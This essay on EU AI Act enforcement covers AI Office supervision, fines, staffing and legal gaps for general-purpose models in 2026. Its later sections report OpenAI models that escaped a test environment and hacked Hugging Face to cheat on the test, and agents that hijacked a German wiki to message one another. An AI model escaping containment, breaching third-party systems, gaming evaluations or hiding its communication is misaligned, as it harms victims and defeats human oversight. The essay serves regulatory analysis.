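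Someone who thinks a developer has breached Article 55 can do little beyond reporting it. In August the AI Office opened a complaint tool for the public, a separate channel for companies that build on a model, and a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers. The software firm could use the companies' channel to complain that the laboratory had neglected its cybersecurity. The applicant could use the public tool, but the Act gives her no right to an investigation, to see the laboratory's Model Report, or to compensation.

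People harmed by a model may still have a claim under other laws. A non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

### One supervisor for a model and the system built on it

The AI Omnibus brought parts of both sets of rules under the AI Office. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same company or group of companies developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. There are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and for some systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are, or are built into, very large online platforms and search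 engines.

The national authority supervises our recruitment tool, because the software firm built it on the laboratory's model. If the laboratory sold its own recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool, including whether the tool's design allowed human oversight. The supermarket would still answer to the national authority, because the AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. The national authority would therefore also enforce the duty to explain, which falls on the deployer.

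The exception is a laboratory that uses its own tool to hire staff. The AI Office would then supervise everything, including the explanation. Article 75c also provides the missing fine, because it covers infringements of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". A job applicant rejected by a frontier laboratory could therefore have stronger protection when the employer fails to explain its decision than one rejected by a supermarket. Legislators probably didn't intend this, and it will help very few people.

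| Breach | Highest fine for a large company | Who enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An employer doesn't tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system | €15 million or 3% of turnover | National authority |
| An employer refuses an explanation under Article 86 | Whatever national law provides | National authority |
| A developer that hires with its own tool refuses an explanation under Article 86 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | AI Office |
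| A company refuses an explanation under the GDPR | €20 million or 4% of turnover | Data protection authority |
| A developer breaches Article 55 or refuses an information request | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Commission, through the AI Office |

Articles 75a to 75d set out the AI Office's powers over the systems it supervises. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to keep data. If a company offers binding commitments, the AI Office can accept them and close the case. To force a company to comply, it can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which is about €4.1 million for a company with annual turnover of €30 billion. It must show the company its preliminary findings before it decides, and publish its decisions.

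Articles 91 to 93 contain no comparable power to enter premises to investigate a model. But the AI Office may use what it learns about a system for any purpose under the AI Act, including enforcing Article 55. An inspection concerning an AI laboratory's chatbot could therefore produce evidence about the underlying model. However, inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco.

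Having one supervisor would also make it easier to connect individual complaints with the review of models. If 30 applicants complained about a hiring tool that the laboratory itself sold, their complaints and the laboratory's Model Report would go to the same office. A national authority that suspects a problem with such a tool can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office must answer within four months. But most hiring tools will probably come from firms that use somebody else's model, and for those tools the authorities still have to cooperate.

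The AI Office will also have time to build a case, because Article 75c gives it five years to act. Under draft rules from October, six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Many generations of models could be released in ten years, so a late fine might do more to deter future breaches than to protect anyone from the original one.

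### What the AI Office did from August to December

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that all the recipients provide general-purpose models, and that those with systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. His firm represents such providers, and he had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

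Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in October the Commission confirmed it was also asking whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Constantin adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

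By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or an order under Article 55. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

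Four months is not long for a regulator dealing with its first cases, so the lack of fines is little evidence of how strict it will be. A bigger concern is how much it can find out for itself. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. That is about a third of the 100 that the Code's chairs had asked for. Suppose ten companies each release two models a year, and five people spend 20 working days testing each model for each of the four required risks. That would take 8,000 working days, roughly all that 36 people have in a year. The unit can therefore repeat only a few of the tests, though it can read every Model Report.

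The AI Office has outside help. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser, and *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026) mentions the Act's scientific panel and a pool of specialised safety firms. But the Office still depends heavily on what companies tell it. In October the panel warned the Commission that many incidents may go unreported. In the November open letter, safety groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about computing power and test results.

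OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring and used it to send one another messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report but wouldn't say when. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI complied with Article 55, which requires companies to report "without undue delay". The Commission's spokesperson said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take.

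Politics may also limit what the AI Office does. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US government might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. His colleague Axel Voss hoped that an office with so little capacity wouldn't waste its energy on "niche concerns". Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT feared the opposite, that the Commission would follow the headlines and spend all its resources on cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks that developers must address. But none of the safety questions that have become public so far mentions discrimination, which fits Lazaro Cabrera's fear.

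### The Hugging Face breach

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't notice for days. The models carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

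Benifei, Parliament's negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, and wanted the AI Office to be more proactive. But in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official says both companies had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. Both accounts may be right, since the Commission doesn't necessarily tell Parliament what companies report in confidence.

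It is unclear whether the Act covers the breach. Article 2(8), quoted in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, exempts research, testing and development of AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that this exemption probably puts the breach outside the Act's reporting rules. The lawyer Barry Scannell told Euronews that the law was not written with agents escaping during testing in mind. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to count an agent's escape as a company putting it into service.

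But OpenAI was testing two models, and the exemption may not cover both. According to International Security Journal's *OpenAI and Hugging Face detail AI-driven security incident*, one was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Digital SME, a European association of smaller technology companies, argues that OpenAI had to secure GPT-5.6 Sol and report serious incidents because the model was already on sale in Europe. This is a good argument because Article 2(8) exempts only testing before release. OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model did most of the damage, or that the version of Sol in the test differed from the one it sold. The Commission would need the test records to check either claim.

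For the unreleased model, the Commission has to rely on other parts of the Act. Article 55 covers systemic risks that come from developing a model. The duty to notify the Commission can also begin before training ends, which would make little sense if the Act applied only after release. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, explicitly covers development and internal use, but it is a voluntary aid to complying with the Act and can't widen the Act's scope.

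One way to reconcile these provisions is that the Commission can't tell a laboratory how to test an unreleased model, but can hold the laboratory responsible for what the tests revealed once it releases the model. If OpenAI later sold the unreleased model, it would have to explain in its risk assessment why a model that broke out of one test was safe enough for customers. On this reading, the breach would be important evidence about a later release, but not an offence in itself.

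The Commission seems to want the Act to cover models that escape during testing. An official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has users in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the incidents as a test of whether the Act covers such escapes. The policy is sensible but hard to find in Article 2(8). The criterion there is whether somebody has placed the model on the market, not whether the model has affected the market, and a company that loses control of a model hasn't offered it to anyone.

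Timing is a further obstacle to a fine. OpenAI's duties applied in July 2026, but the Commission's power to fine developers began three weeks later, so OpenAI could argue that a fine for the breach itself would be retroactive. The Commission had also promised signatories some leniency during that first year. The Commission would have a stronger case if it examined what OpenAI did from August onwards, for instance whether the company improved its test environments and updated its risk assessments. The November questions about changes since the incidents are consistent with this approach.

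### Models that a company keeps to itself

A laboratory might also use its best model for years without selling it, a gap that Papadatos of SaferAI called crucial. Apollo Research thinks the testing exemption ends once a company puts an AI system to use, even if only its own staff use it. Apollo is less sure about models, because the Act applies to providers who place general-purpose models on the market and doesn't mention putting them into service.

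Recital 97 treats a model as on the market if its developer builds it into a system that the developer sells or puts into service. But the Act's duties for models don't apply if a company uses its own model only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, and people's rights aren't affected.

Suppose the laboratory has a frontier model that it keeps secret and doesn't sell. If it uses the model only to study how neural networks learn, the systemic-risk duties probably don't apply. If the model writes most of the code for the laboratory's chatbot, it is arguably essential to a product. If the model ranks the laboratory's job applicants, it affects their rights, and the exception no longer applies. Using the model for hiring could therefore bring it under the systemic-risk rules, though the laboratory could easily avoid this by using a different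 model.

Another gap concerns systems used only outside the EU. Under the Act, a company's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if that use is in the EU. A laboratory that ran its most capable system only in California could therefore argue that it had neither sold the system nor put it into service in the EU.

Even if the law did cover such a model, the AI Office would first have to learn that it existed. A company that has signed the Code might have to mention it among the development plans in the Model Report for a released model. If the company hasn't signed the Code or has no model on the EU market, the AI Office might learn of the model only from an employee who used the whistleblower tool.
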